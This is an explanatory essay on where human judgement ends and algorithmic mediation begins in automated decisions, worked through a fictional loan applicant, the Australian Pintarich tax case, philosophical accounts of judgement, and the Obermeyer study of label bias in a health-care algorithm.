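# Where human judgement ends and algorithmic mediation begins in automated decisions

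## The stages of an automated decision and the people in them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions or to prepare them for people to make. Banks use it for loans, employers to sift job applications, and welfare offices to work out who qualifies for a benefit. The software's share of the work varies a great deal. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives spam filtering as an example of a fully automatic decision, since the filter takes messages out of an inbox without anyone looking at them first. His example of a partly automatic decision is a bank employee deciding whether a customer can borrow after reading a system's assessment of the customer's credit.

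People usually speak of human decisions and machine decisions as two different kinds, and governments have begun to attach rights to the difference. According to *The right to human decision*, a paper on law and ethics, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some version of the idea that when an algorithm makes an important decision, such as one about a housing loan, a person with final authority should be able to review it. Such a right presupposes that someone can tell the two kinds apart. In practice, many people and several programs handle a loan decision before it reaches the applicant, and it is not obvious which of them made it.

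### Algorithms, models and predictions

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, exact enough for a computer to carry out. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests thinking of it, as a rough rule of thumb, as a computer program. A rule as simple as "If the applicant earns less than 15,000 euros a year, refuse" is an algorithm, and a clerk could follow it as well as a computer.

A person wrote that rule. In machine learning, people supply past cases, and a program called a learning algorithm works out the rule from them. In *An Introduction to Responsible Machine Learning*, Weerts describes a learning algorithm as building a mathematical model by "learning" from data. The model is a formula that takes in facts about a new case and returns a number.

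A very small model for loans might look like this (all the figures are invented). Start from −3.0. Add 0.8 for each payment the applicant missed in the past year. Add 2.0 times the share of her credit limit that she is using, and take off 0.1 for each year she has spent in her present job. Call the total *s*. A standard function then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

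An applicant with one missed payment, 60% of her limit in use and nine years in her job gets *s* = −3.0 + 0.8 + 1.2 − 0.9 = −1.9, which makes *p* about 0.13.

The 0.8 and the 2.0 come from training; nobody typed them in. The learning algorithm starts with arbitrary numbers and runs the formula on a large file of past borrowers. The file records whether each one defaulted (failed to repay as agreed), and this recorded outcome is called the label. When the formula gives a low probability of default to someone who defaulted, or a high one to someone who repaid, the algorithm shifts the numbers a little to reduce the error. It goes over the file repeatedly until further shifts stop helping. Real credit models use many more facts, and some kinds fit their numbers by other methods, but in all of them "learning" roughly means adjusting a formula until its output matches the records.

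The model outputs a prediction. If its probabilities are accurate, about 13 of every 100 applicants who score 0.13 will default, but the score does not show whether this applicant will be one of them. Nor does it determine whether the bank should lend, refuse, lend half the sum or ask for a guarantor. To choose an action, the bank needs a further rule. The simplest is a threshold, the predicted probability at which the action changes. A bank with a threshold of 0.10 would refuse her, while a bank with a threshold of 0.20, perhaps because it earns more on each good loan, would lend to her on the same prediction.

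### One loan application from start to finish

The decision pipeline is the whole sequence from setting a goal to the act that affects a person. For our applicant, it starts in a meeting at the bank, long before she fills in a form. The managers might want to lend more to first-time borrowers without losing more money than last year. This goal is vague and has more than one part, so a learning algorithm cannot use it until somebody replaces it with an outcome that the records contain. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes this replacement, called the target, as something the decision makers consider equivalent to their goal or at least a reasonable substitute for it. Here the managers choose default within two years as the target, before any algorithm is involved.

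A credit agency, separate from the bank, does the next part. Its staff gather payment records, decide which facts about borrowers the formula may use, and start the training. The learning algorithm then sets the weights, the first step that software carries out, using the facts and the target label that people have chosen. The bank receives a finished model. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an organisation that starts using such a system rarely makes all the relevant decisions about it, because others have already made many of them. This arrangement is common in finance. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of a survey by the UK's central bank and its financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), states that third-party products made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those with high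 materiality, meaning the systems that matter most to the firm.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes three ways to automate decisions like the bank's. In the first, programmers translate a written lending policy into code, so people still set the rule and the computer only applies it. In the second, the agency trains a model on loan officers' past decisions, so the label is the officer's decision and the model reproduces the officers' judgement, including its faults. In the third, which our example follows, the agency trains on repayment histories, so the label is what borrowers went on to do and the rule comes from the data. The chapter adds that people can apply this third kind of rule by hand. A branch officer could work out the formula above with a pocket calculator and no software, even though no person wrote the rule.

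All the human choices so far (the goal, the data, the label and the kind of rule) are upstream, meaning that people made them before this applicant's case arrived and for thousands of applicants at once.

She then applies by filling in a form on the bank's website. The bank's system fetches her file from the agency, and the model returns 0.13. During those few seconds only the applicant acts, and the model receives only the facts that fit a field on the form or in the file. That restriction can matter a lot. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated system for deciding who should get a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for an amputee because of the amputation.

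The bank's own software compares 0.13 with the threshold of 0.10, which the bank's risk committee chose months earlier, and displays "refuse" on a screen. It could instead send the refusal letter itself. Whether a person considers the result before the letter goes out depends on the decision mode, which is how the bank divides the work of deciding between people and software.

At our bank, a loan officer makes the decision. He opens the case and sees the score, the advice and a one-page digest of the file made by another program. He looks up the applicant's employer in a search engine, reads the first few results, finds a report of layoffs, and confirms the refusal. He could have departed from the system's advice, which is called an override. Because he could influence the outcome while the case was still open, he counts as a human in the loop. If he weighed the applicant's nine years in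 her job against the news of layoffs and formed a view about her, he exercised case-level judgement. Alternatively, he may have clicked "confirm" after four seconds, and the bank's log might look the same. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people often "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to decide the individual case properly.

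Firms say they mostly keep a person at this stage. The British survey asked about AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over several steps. They differ from scoring models but raise the same question of who acts. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. According to Lewis Silkin, 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to do things like approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the firms that took part and not the whole sector. The results are also self-reported, and a firm can truthfully report that a person decides even if its officers never override the system.

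After the letter goes out, the applicant may appeal. Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. She can tell that to a loan officer, who can see at once why it matters. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, an automated process might give her no equivalent opportunity to point out the error. Removing the payment from her file lowers *s* to −2.7 and the predicted probability to about 0.06. That is below the threshold, so the advice changes to "grant", even though the model and the threshold are the same as before.

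The European Union's revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). Under the directive, applicants like her can request human intervention from the lender when its assessment of them involves automated processing of personal data (Schmiedinger, *Consumer Credit Directive II*, 2024). Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules*, on the Dutch draft rules, lists an explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision as examples of what the consumer may ask for. A review can mean either correcting the file and running the formula again, or setting the score aside and considering from scratch whether the bank should lend to her.

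### Two challenges to the distinction

One challenge to the idea of a machine decision is that every such decision contains human choices. If the software in the example sent the refusal itself, without the officer, that would be about as clear a machine decision as a bank could make. Yet managers would still have chosen to count defaults, the agency's staff would have chosen what went into the file, and a committee would have chosen 0.10. Had it chosen 0.20, the applicant would have her loan. Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly says that AI systems do not come into existence spontaneously, and that behind any decision by such a system is an organisation that decided to use it for the task. On this view, "machine decision" is a misleading name for something that people decided earlier, for many cases at once.

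The other challenge is that a great many decisions which pass as human involve algorithmic mediation, in which software selects, orders, summarises or omits the information on which a person then decides. Suppose the officer was conscientious and took half an hour. He still had the score and the word "refuse" in front of him when he began, he read a digest from which a program had left things out, and he learned of the layoffs because a search engine had placed that report near the top of its results. The same thing happens outside banks. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports the regulator's figure that 80% of people aged 18 to 40 with little experience of investing have turned to AI for help with it. The figure doesn't measure how far the AI influenced them, and some may have ignored what they read. But most people would call the resulting purchases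 the investors' own decisions without asking what a program had shown them.

There are at least three ways to understand the distinction between human and machine decisions. Perhaps it fails, because if people and software both contribute to nearly every decision of this kind, the two labels don't separate one decision from another. It may instead be a matter of degree, with an unaided official towards one end, a refusal that no officer ever sees towards the other, and our loan officer in between, his exact place depending on how he spent his half hour or his four seconds. Or the distinction may hold for each part of the pipeline separately, so that a human chose the goal, software did the scoring, and the confirmation needs to be examined. Some legal scholarship already classifies human involvement by its place in the sequence. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes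 that the right in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, has failed on all the grounds that people give for it, from accuracy to dignity. In place of a general right to a human in the loop, he explores ways of involving people "before, after, and above the loop".

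## What a decision is and whether a machine can make one

People use the word "decision" in at least three senses, and an argument about machines can go wrong by switching between them.

Selection is the least demanding of the three senses. A system decides in this sense if it returns one of several options and would have returned a different one for some other input. The bank's software does this when it compares the applicant's score with the threshold, since a low enough score would have got her the loan.

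A decision can also be a mental act, in which someone settles a question for reasons. The question must be open for that person beforehand, and the person must settle it because of something they take to favour one answer. A loan officer who weighs an applicant's nine years in a job against news of layoffs, and concludes that the bank should refuse the loan, has decided in this sense even if he tells nobody. An officer who clicks "confirm" after four seconds may not have made such a decision.

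In the institutional sense, a decision is an act that changes, under some body of rules, what a person owes, may do or is entitled to. A tax office's binding assessment creates a debt for the taxpayer, but the same figure written on the same paper by the office cleaner does not, however carefully the cleaner worked it out.

Whether a machine can decide depends on which sense of "decide" is meant. Nobody disputes that machines select, and they do so all the time. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine can settle a question for reasons, because they disagree about what that takes. Whether a machine's output can have institutional standing depends largely on what lawmakers enact, and they can grant that standing without taking a view on whether computers think. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a count of 29 Australian provisions,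 across 11 federal agencies, that explicitly let computers make decisions on behalf of the responsible officer.

### A thermostat, a lottery and a speed camera

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees selects between two options, but it has no reasons for its selection and changes nobody's legal position. The claim that machines make decisions is true but trivial if a decision means only this kind of selection.

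Suppose a school has more applicants than places and holds a draw. The draw selects children using a random number that has nothing to do with any of them. The school must honour the winners' places, so the result also has institutional standing. The managers judged only that a draw would be a fair way to choose, and nobody judged, for reasons, that one child should get in and another should not. An institution can therefore make a binding decision about a person without anyone having exercised case-level judgement about that person. Some uses of this method are objectionable. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of employers and lenders who flip coins, and argues that such a lender treats applicants without respect and can't justify the scheme, though its refusals still take effect.

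A speed-camera fine has more of the features people associate with machine decisions. Suppose a camera records a car at 71 in a 60 zone, a program compares the two numbers, and a notice goes out that makes the driver liable for a penalty. The program selects the outcome, and the notice has official force if the law grants it. Nobody has thought about this driver, who may have been taking a child to hospital. If she appeals and an official considers the hospital trip, that consideration is the first mental act in the process.

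One could reply that the camera only carries out what lawmakers decided when they fixed the limit and the penalty. IAPP's *Automated decision making or automated decision execution* makes this distinction with the example of a company that accepts only credit cards issued in the United States. The company has already made the decision, and the machine that rejects a foreign card executes it. The distinction works well for cameras and card checks because they apply one exact criterion that a person chose. It fits the credit model less well. People chose the model's label and data, but nobody chose the 0.8 for a missed payment, so it is harder to say who had already decided to refuse an applicant with her file.

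### The letter in *Pintarich*

Judges have had to consider what happens when the institutional act and the mental act do not match. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) told Joseph Pintarich that he owed $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the ATO to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart with the legal power to cancel it, took on the request and discussed a lump-sum payment with Pintarich by telephone, but the two men understood differently what the payment would cover.

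On 8 December Celantano keyed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. He did not read the resulting letter before it went out. It committed the ATO to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this sum as including an estimated amount of interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The ATO later told him that the letter had been a mistake, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the ATO had no power to do this, because it had already decided the matter in his favour in December 2014.

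Pintarich lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant he would owe nothing more on the account if he paid the lump sum. They nevertheless held that the ATO had not decided to cancel the interest, because such a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano, the ATO officer, had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that amounts above $75,000 needed a more senior officer's approval.

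The majority did not rule that computers cannot make decisions. The program in this case filled in a letter but never assessed the request. Celantano had made up his mind about one part of the letter, the extra time to pay, and the majority found a mental process missing only for the interest. They accepted that their two-part test might not suit every issue. The statute allows an officer to cancel interest only if "satisfied" of certain things, such as that cancelling it would be fair and reasonable, and the majority noted that there was no evidence Celantano had been satisfied of any of them. That wording comes close to explicitly requiring a mental act, whereas a law that fixes a penalty for driving at 71 in a 60 zone need not require one.

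Justice Kerr, in dissent, would have held the ATO bound by its letter. He pointed out that the two-part test came from a case in which a tribunal member had plainly made up his mind and the dispute was about when his decision became final, so he thought it a poor guide to this case. He also cited a case in which two organisers had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The local council refused one application by granting the other, whether or not anyone there had considered the refusal. He observed that government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, so the human mental process in the majority's test might soon be "an artefact of the past".

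Kerr proposed asking instead whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He still thought authority mattered, so a person could safely ignore a tax demand issued by a dog catcher. But Celantano had authority and was doing his job, and Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking. If officials could disown such letters by testifying about what they were thinking, nobody could rely on them, and Pintarich's bank had relied on this one when it lent money. Kerr also found it artificial for the ATO to stand by the payment date in the letter while disowning the rest.

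The majority conceded that people might see the result as unfair but called the circumstances "quite unusual". Kerr doubted that they would stay unusual. According to Huggins, the High Court refused in October 2018 to hear a further appeal.

Kerr's worry about reliance is about who should bear the cost of an agency's mistake, and a court could settle that without defining a decision. It could hold the agency to its promise under contract law, or under estoppel, which stops someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. Pintarich's lawyers tried to add both arguments on appeal, but all three judges ruled that it was too late. The polo case is a more direct objection to the majority's view because, like the school lottery, it shows an institution deciding something that nobody in it had considered.

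David Tan's later article "The Thought Problem", whose abstract appears on barnoldlaw (2023), goes further in Kerr's direction. It includes a principle under which an algorithm's output can count as a decision if outsiders would take the agency's conduct for the product of a thinking person. Read literally, the principle oddly would not cover speed-camera fines, since most drivers know that nobody thought about their fine. Kerr's version avoids this problem because it requires only that people would understand the act as a decision.

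### Accounts that reserve judgement for people

Some writers think the law of standing overlooks what matters. They hold that a certain kind of thinking belongs to people, and that something is lost when machines do it instead, even when the law permits it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, made an early version of the argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he contrasted deciding, a computational activity that can eventually be programmed, with choosing, the product of judgement, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. His "deciding" is close to selection, and his "choosing" is a demanding form of the mental act. He concluded that we should never let computers make important decisions, because they will always lack compassion and wisdom.

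Weizenbaum's position combines a prediction about what computers will lack with a rule about what people should let them do, and someone could accept the rule while doubting the prediction. It is also hard to say what evidence would have changed his mind about the prediction. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and he was shocked at how readily people told it intimate things. After that, a computer's sympathetic conversation could hardly have impressed him. He would have wanted evidence that compassion had caused the machine's choice. Today's language models write far better about compassion than ELIZA could, but he had already learned to distrust that kind of evidence.

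The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguishes reckoning from judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). Reckoning is his word for the calculation that computers do, often better than people, and it includes machine learning. Judgement, in his view, requires a commitment to the world that the calculation is about. Someone who judges knows that a record can misrepresent the person it describes, cares whether it does, and takes responsibility for the consequences.

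The caregiver assessment from the previous section, in which an assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee, is a good test case for judgement. A system that only reckons would take "none" as its input and continue. On Cantwell Smith's account, a system would show some evidence of judgement if it worked out that the form misdescribed this person and refused to proceed until someone had checked. A current language model may well flag the discrepancy if the amputation appears elsewhere in the file, which the credit model cannot do. But it could do this by detecting that two pieces of text conflict, without any concern for the person. Stronger evidence would be a system that kept checking its records against the facts without being asked, even when the false record made its task easier.

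*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) takes its standard from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, whom *Judging Computation* lists among the writers Weizenbaum had read. The article uses three of her ideas. Plurality means that people meet as distinct individuals and as equals. Natality is the human power to begin something new. Judgement means evaluating a particular case by considering how others would see it from where they stand.

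According to the article, algorithmic decision-making fails on all three. It treats a person as a sum of data points. It assumes that correlations from past data will continue to hold, so a firm that hires by algorithm gets more of the kind of employee it already has. People cannot argue with it, so those who want a different outcome can only game the inputs. The article concludes that algorithms might find new means but "cannot find new ends". For example, a program that invents recipes may combine flavours in a new way, but it will not realise that tonight's guests would rather order pizza and talk about their relationship problems.

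Part of this argument assumed that artificial intelligence works only within one domain, which was reasonable in 2021 but is not true of general-purpose language models. A chatbot told about the guests and their troubles may well advise forgetting the recipe. A user can also give such a system an argument and see its answer change, so gaming the inputs is no longer the only option. But it may change its answer for a bad argument too, and then it is unclear whether anyone has persuaded it. The article's description of the credit model is still accurate.

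Other parts of the account do not depend on what a system can do. Arendtian judgement happens among equals who share a world and answer to each other for how they interpret it, so a clever output would not be enough to show that a machine judges. The machine would at least have to revise the purpose of a task for reasons it could defend to the people affected, and those people would need grounds to treat it as one of themselves. Current systems can propose a different goal when someone describes a situation to them, which is relevant to the first condition but has little bearing on the second.

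The same standard excludes many human decisions. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* suggests that the best alternative to an algorithm is often a diverse group talking face to face, rather than one person with their own biases. A loan officer working alone with a score and a queue of cases would also do poorly by this standard. The article calls algorithms ideal where the goal needs no debate and the criteria for success are clear, as in games, but ill suited to fields like social work, where part of the job is deciding with the client what the goal should be.

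Many real tasks have some of both, and governments have started using language models for them. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for disputes over unemployment benefits. A system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and supply its own analysis. A human referee would review this and, if they agreed, sign and issue the decision. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

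The signature gives the ruling its standing, and the system plainly selects. It is harder to tell how far the written analysis, which looks like a set of reasons, affects the recommendation. One could test this by changing the facts the analysis cites, and then changing facts that should not matter, such as the claimant's name. A system whose recommendation changed only in the first case would be responding to relevant considerations, which is part of settling a question for reasons. Weizenbaum, Cantwell Smith and *Old Facts, New Beginnings* would all say, on different grounds, that settling a question for reasons requires more than this.

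### Are human decisions algorithms too?

A different response is to deny that human deciding is special. Coglianese and Lai (2022) take this approach in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, answering critics who call governments' use of machine learning too complex, too opaque and too prone to bias.

Coglianese and Lai start from the familiar sense of an algorithm as a series of steps. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), a short version of their argument, gives cooking recipes as an example. They then argue that the brain operates algorithmically through complex neural networks, and that groups of people also decide by algorithms, as in legislative, judicial and administrative procedures. These human algorithms fail in well-known ways: individuals forget, tire and discriminate, and organisations fall into groupthink. Digital algorithms can be more accurate, faster and more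 consistent. Coglianese and Lai conclude that governments face a choice between human and digital algorithms, and should decide case by case according to which works better.

The word "algorithm" changes meaning across these steps. A recipe is a set of explicit instructions that one person can write down and another can follow. Administrative procedures are partly like that, since they require officials to give notice, hold a hearing and issue a ruling by a certain date. But they also contain instructions such as the one in Pintarich's tax statute, to consider whether cancelling the interest would be fair and reasonable. A procedure can require an official to judge without containing any steps for doing so.

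The brain fits the recipe sense of "algorithm" even less well, because nobody can write down the steps by which a loan officer forms a view of an applicant. If the brain runs an algorithm, the word must mean something much broader, perhaps any orderly process that turns inputs into outputs, which would include digestion. The two writers mention that neural networks in the brain inspired some machine-learning methods, but a method can be inspired by the brain without working like it. In an earlier report, *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, Coglianese put quotation marks around "algorithms" when he first applied the word to human decision-making. He dropped them a page later, where he presented the choice as one between digital and human algorithms.

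A defender could say that the mind is a kind of computation, in the full sense that cognitive scientists debate. If so, a machine could in principle settle questions for reasons, since brains already do so by computing. But it would not follow that any existing machine does. The credit model in our example computes, but computing is not enough, since a pocket calculator also computes and does not settle questions for reasons.

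The argument's practical conclusion survives the shift in meaning. Even with "algorithm" replaced by "way of deciding" throughout, it remains true that human officials make mistakes and that a fair assessment compares a new system with the officials it would replace, not with a perfect system. Whether the machine would do better in a particular office then has to be measured. But the argument no longer supports the idea that human and machine decisions are the same kind of thing, because that idea came from using one word for both.

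The two positions are also closer than they seem. Coglianese and Lai say that officials should first check that a task's goals are clear enough to specify precisely, and *Old Facts, New Beginnings* would allow algorithms under much the same condition. They differ on how many public decisions meet it. Solove and Matsumi (2024), who are wary of optimism about AI, count emotion, morality and value judgements among the challenges for machines that decide about people. If they are right, goals may be hard to specify precisely in the very cases where a decision matters most to someone.

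### Bureaucracies as the thing replaced

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that machine learning should be compared with bureaucracies rather than with individual people. They call it a strawman to say that machine learning needs no special scrutiny because people are black boxes too, and often more biased. Bureaucracies have traditionally made many high-stakes decisions, including those about hiring, credit and university admission, using formal rules to guide many people with defined roles. Organisations adopted such rules partly because individual minds are inconsistent and hard to inspect. They often added duties to give reasons, use the right information and let people challenge the result.

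If that is so, the failings of the human mind do little to excuse a machine, because they are the reason the safeguards exist. An official must give reasons because nobody can look inside her head, and by the same logic an opaque model calls for more explanation. The reply also bears on Coglianese and Lai's argument, although they include administrative procedures among their human algorithms. A comparison of accuracy can leave out whether the applicant can still tell someone that the missed payment belongs to another customer.

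The chapter claims this only for many decisions, and its account of automation includes exceptions. Software that learns to grade essays from teachers' past marks replaces individual judgement. Even within bureaucracies, automation strengthens consistency, which was one purpose of the rules, because a program applies the same scheme to everyone. But a consistent rule can still be arbitrary. The chapter's example is a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers, which has no effect on how fast the team is.

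In a large office, one person may gather the facts, another apply the rule and a third sign, without any of them deciding the whole question on the basis of reasons. Arendt called this feature of bureaucracy "rule by nobody". The mental process that the majority in *Pintarich* required was therefore sometimes missing from official decisions before any computer wrote the letters. A well-run bureaucracy could instead offer a stated reason and an officer who had to answer for it.

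## Human value choices inside a machine-learning system

No officer can answer for the 0.8 that the credit model adds for a missed payment. But people chose the goal, the label, the records and several other things that the learning algorithm used to calculate that number, and they could reasonably have made each choice differently.

A value choice in building a model is one that the facts leave open, so whoever makes it has to rank outcomes, such as refusing a good borrower and losing the bank money. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), includes among these choosing cut-offs, choosing which factors to treat as irrelevant, and deciding which kinds of error are acceptable. Some other choices, such as whether to store incomes in euros or cents, matter only to the people building the model.

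### The problem, the label, the records and the features

The bank set out to predict how likely each applicant was to default. It could instead have asked whether our applicant could repay a smaller loan, or avoid default with a longer repayment period. Those questions are harder to answer from past records, because each borrower took only one loan on one set of terms. But asking them might have led the bank to offer her half the sum instead of refusing her. According to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), when an algorithm proves unsuitable for real use, the trouble often starts with how the problem was formulated, or with measuring one thing in place of another that can't be observed.

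That replacement produces the label. The managers chose default within two years, and someone then had to define default. Suppose the agency counts everyone who falls ninety days behind as having defaulted. Of every 100 borrowers like our applicant, 13 fall that far behind, but 5 of those later repay everything. If the label covered only debts that borrowers never repaid, her probability would be 0.08 instead of 0.13, and the bank would lend to her because 0.08 is below its threshold of 0.10.

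The agency also decides whose records to use. Borrowers default less when jobs are plentiful, so a model trained only on good years might start from −3.4 instead of −3.0. Her total would then be −2.3 and her probability 0.09, again just low enough. A model trained on a recession would tend to overestimate risk. If the agency uses both kinds of year, someone still has to decide how many of each to include, and that depends partly on whether the bank is more worried about losing money or turning good customers away. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) finds such value judgements in the size and inclusiveness of training data and in how people gather it.

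The agency also chooses the features, which are the facts about a borrower that the formula may use. Our applicant benefits from her nine years in one job, but the agency could leave out job tenure because counting it disadvantages people who stopped work to care for a child. If the typical borrower has spent five years in a job, the starting number might fall to −3.5 to make up for the missing feature. Her total would then be −3.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 = −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18. This formula would be worse for our applicant but better for a parent who has just gone back to work.

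### Medical costs as a label for medical need

The effect of a label is hard to see from outside a company, because companies rarely show researchers how they trained a model. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually good access to a commercial program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

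The researchers had data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Each year the program calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, without using the patient's race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for extra care and asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

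Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Their blood tests and blood pressure readings were also worse on average. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the gap closed, the Black share of patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

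The cause was the choice of label, the quantity the program was trained to predict. Its makers wanted to find patients with complex health needs, but they trained it to predict total medical spending. It did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty poorer patients have getting to a clinic, and discrimination or mistrust once they are there. A program that predicted spending accurately would therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

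The label was a reasonable choice because the hospitals wanted the extra care partly to save money, and insurers' claims contain exact costs. To find out how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three models of their own on the same patients, changing only the label. They held back a third of the data to test the models. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

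| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe all three models as predicting reasonably well, and any of the three labels could pass for a measure of who would benefit. But the patients picked by the model in the last row account for about a quarter less spending than those picked by the model in the first row, which would matter to a hospital concerned mainly with its budget. The data on each label's effects don't show whether the hospital should care more about spending or illness.

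The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same predictors and training process but changed the label to a mixture of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They then planned to build a better label into a later version.

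The figures describe one product as it worked more than ten years ago, but Susienka still lists the study among her examples of bias in medical assessment. She adds that collecting more data may not solve this kind of problem, since a model is especially likely to pick up an injustice that is widespread. Credit scores have a similar problem. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that they predict outcomes related to income, so they carry over existing differences in pay and employment.

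### The error measure and the choice among models

A learning algorithm adjusts its numbers to reduce error, so someone has to define how much each error counts. A standard measure adds a penalty of −ln(*p*) for each borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − *p*) for each who repaid, where *p* is the predicted probability of default. If 13 of 100 past borrowers with files like our applicant's defaulted, the total penalty is smallest when the model predicts 0.13 for them, so this measure pushes predictions towards the true frequency.

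Now suppose the agency counts every default five times because its customers are especially afraid of bad loans. The 13 defaulters then count as 65, and the penalty is smallest at 65 / (65 + 87), or 0.43. Nothing about the applicant has changed, but the bank's screen shows 0.43 instead of 0.13. If the bank takes this for an ordinary probability, it will refuse her. Susienka describes a bank that similarly cares less about assessing people accurately than about avoiding risky borrowers, even if it also loses some safe ones.

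Even after these choices, more than one model usually fits the records. When several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, this is called model multiplicity. It can arise even when the records and the label stay the same, whereas in the hospital study, changing the label changed what the models predicted.

In the bank's file, people who miss payments may also tend to be the people who use most of their credit limit. The learning algorithm then can't tell exactly how much of the risk belongs to each fact. Our formula adds 0.8 for a missed payment and 2.0 times the share of the limit in use. A rival formula might start from −3.4, add 0.2 for a missed payment and 3.0 times the share of the limit, and take off the same 0.1 for each year in the job. For our applicant, the rival gives

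*s* = −3.4 + 0.2 + 1.8 − 0.9 = −2.3

and a probability of 0.09, so the bank lends to her. Another applicant has missed no payments, uses her whole credit limit and has been in her job for thirteen years. The original formula gives her 0.09 and the rival gives her 0.15, so the two women trade places. If such trades balance out over the whole file, the formulas are equally accurate, and accuracy gives the agency no reason to prefer either.

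The agency could choose the formula that is easier to explain, or the one that refuses fewer young people. It could also send both women to a loan officer because the formulas give conflicting results for them. More likely, it never looks for an alternative formula. Training a large model often starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce a different model, so chance may have decided an application like hers. If several banks buy the same model, the same chance result will count against her at each of them.

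Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one conclusion. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that people who look for values only in the data and the uses of the output overlook choices inside the design. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, thinks some arguments from underdetermination to values are too quick, because considerations about knowledge also guide the design of learning algorithms. For example, a developer may prefer simple formulas because they tend to predict new cases better, a reason unrelated to who ought to get a loan. But Sterkenburg concludes that applying these considerations inevitably brings in other values. Our two formulas are equally simple, so only chance or some further aim could decide between them.

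### The threshold and the fairness constraint

The threshold is the easiest of the choices to connect with values, because a short calculation gives the answer once someone has put a cost on each mistake. Let *R* be the cost of refusing a good payer and *D* the cost of lending to a defaulter. If the probability of default is *p*, lending has an expected cost of *pD*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. The bank should refuse when

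*pD* > (1 − *p*)*R*

which rearranges to

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *D*).

If refusing an applicant who would repay costs 1 and lending to one who defaults costs 5, the bank refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 1/6, or about 0.167. An applicant at 0.13 gets her loan, because the expected cost is 0.65 for lending and 0.87 for refusing. If a default costs 9 instead, the threshold falls to 0.10 and the expected cost of lending rises to 1.17, so the bank refuses her even though the model, her file and the prediction are the same.

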